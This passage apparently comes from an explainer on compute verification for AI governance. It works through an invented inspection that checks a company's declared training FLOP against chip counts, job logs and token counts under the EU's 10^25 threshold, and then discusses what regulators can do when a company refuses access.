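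The politics aren't encouraging either. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reported that Trump told other leaders at the summit that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, although he told Fox News that he and Xi both want moderate safety rules. Guo Shan, an economist quoted in the article, thinks a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China has reduced the chance of AI safety talks.

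The incident channel could still create some of the institutions that verification would need. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says that both governments would first have to require their AI companies to report serious incidents at home, and would probably need dedicated technical staff. The same staff could later exchange declarations about compute, but neither government has announced a plan for that.

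### An invented inspection

This invented example uses the methods from earlier sections. A company declares that it trained a dense model with 130 billion parameters on a dataset of 10 trillion tokens. It reports 6 × 130 billion × 10 trillion, or 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's higher threshold of 10^25.

The training site has 6,000 chips with a known peak rate of 400 TFLOPS and 10,000 unnamed chips that the company says are between 156 and 312 TFLOPS. All of them worked on the run for 90 days, or about 7.78 million seconds. From experience with similar hardware, the inspector assumes a utilization of 25% to 45% for the known chips and 10% to 50% for the others. Multiplying number, speed, time and utilization gives:

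known chips: 4.7 × 10^24 to 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP

unnamed chips: 1.2 × 10^24 to 1.21 × 10^25 FLOP

The hardware estimate of the total is between 5.9 × 10^24 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The declared figure falls within this range, but so does a figure twice the legal threshold. Erben and colleagues suggest treating two estimates that differ by more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. Here the declaration would pass their test, because even the highest hardware estimate is less than three times the declared figure.

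This case is difficult because of the length of the run. At the same speeds, a run of less than 43 days would have stayed below 10^25 under all of these assumptions, and a run of more than 154 days would have passed it under all of them. The inspector could have closed either case without learning anything more about the chips.

The inspector starts by testing a sample of the unnamed chip. A speed test and a measurement of the silicon put its peak rate between 230 and 250 TFLOPS, which narrows the range for the whole run to between 6.5 × 10^24 and 1.8 × 10^25. This is a modest gain for a fairly intrusive step, because the peak rate was uncertain only by a factor of two, while the unnamed chips' utilization is still uncertain by a factor of five.

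The job logs are more useful because they show that the run was a single pipeline that hardly ever stopped, and that the known chips handled 53 of the model's 80 equal layers. Every token passed through all 80 layers, so the known chips must have done about 66% of the computation. The inspector can therefore multiply the known chips' operations by 80/53 to get a total of between 7.0 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25 operations.

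This calculation doesn't use the unnamed chips' speed. If the inspector had read the logs first, the sample test wouldn't have changed the estimate. This shortcut works only when the different types of chip share every training step. If a run moved from one type to another, the inspector couldn't infer the work done on one from the work done on the other.

The last step is to count parameters and tokens. The inspector confirms the 130 billion parameters from the model's files and calculates from the logs that the model was trained on 14 trillion tokens (875,000 steps of 16 million tokens each). The company had calculated its compute from the size of its dataset, 10 trillion tokens, but had used part of the dataset more than once. The correct figure is 6 × 130 billion × 14 trillion, or 1.09 × 10^25 FLOP.

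| Evidence so far | Lowest total, FLOP | Highest total, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts, running time and assumed utilization | 5.9 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Sample test added | 6.5 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Division of layers added | 7.0 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| Parameters and processed tokens added | 1.09 × 10^25 | about 1.2 × 10^25 |

The highest figure in the last row includes the compute used for attention, which the short formula leaves out. Adding it can only raise the total, so it can't bring the run below the threshold.

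Checking the token count is the most decisive step because it alone puts the whole range on one side of the threshold. The hardware evidence could not have exposed the mistake by itself, because the known chips' utilization would have looked ordinary either way. It was about 39% with the actual 14 trillion tokens and would have been about 28% with 10 trillion.

This result holds only if the logs are genuine. A dishonest company could have deleted 250,000 steps from them, and the remaining 625,000 would have matched both its declaration and the hardware estimate. Erben and colleagues accept that comparing a provider's documents with one another can't detect fraud without access to the hardware. The inspector should therefore rerun some randomly chosen segments, as described earlier, before relying on the number of steps.

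If the segments match, the inspector can report that the run used about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and that the company must notify the European Commission. That is 40% more than the company declared, so the declaration also falls outside the Commission's 30% margin. The evidence is consistent with an honest mistake, and the inspector has no basis for calling it fraud.

The inspector can't report that the site did nothing else, because the declared run used only about a fifth of the unnamed chips' peak capacity. Some of the rest was unavoidable waiting, but some might have gone to another job. The sample test is valuable here because estimating a chip's spare capacity requires knowing its speed. Ruling out a second run would require the power measurements or other checks described earlier.

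### If the operator refuses access

The inspector's conclusions depend on what the company withholds. If it refuses only to provide sample chips, the finding about the declared run stands, because the logs and the token count don't depend on the unnamed chips' speed. If it allows the sample test but withholds the logs and the model's files, the range remains 6.5 × 10^24 to 1.8 × 10^25, and the inspector can't establish whether the run crossed the threshold.

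If the company refuses every request, the inspector has only the original range, which holds only if the chip counts and running time are reliable. The inspector can report that the run may have exceeded 10^25, but not that it did. The inspector can also report that specific records would probably have settled the question and that the company withheld them.

Baker and colleagues note that a rule could make that refusal to cooperate a violation in itself, and that authorities could also presume that the company had broken the underlying limit, as in nuclear non-proliferation. Regulators would then treat the model as if its training run had used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the top of the range, until the company showed otherwise. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, and Erben and colleagues think it could, on its own initiative, classify a model as posing systemic risk if the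 provider appears not to have complied.

A presumption is fair only if the company has a realistic way to rebut it. A company might refuse an inspection because its government forbids foreign inspectors to enter the site, or because it would have to reveal a supplier. The regulator could offer to have a neutral expert examine the logs and the model's files instead, since these are enough to determine whether the model is above 10^25 without identifying the chips. If the company also refuses that, the regulator has good grounds to apply the duties for models above 10^25. Its decision should give the refusal of access as the reason and should not present 2.1 × 10^25 as a measurement.
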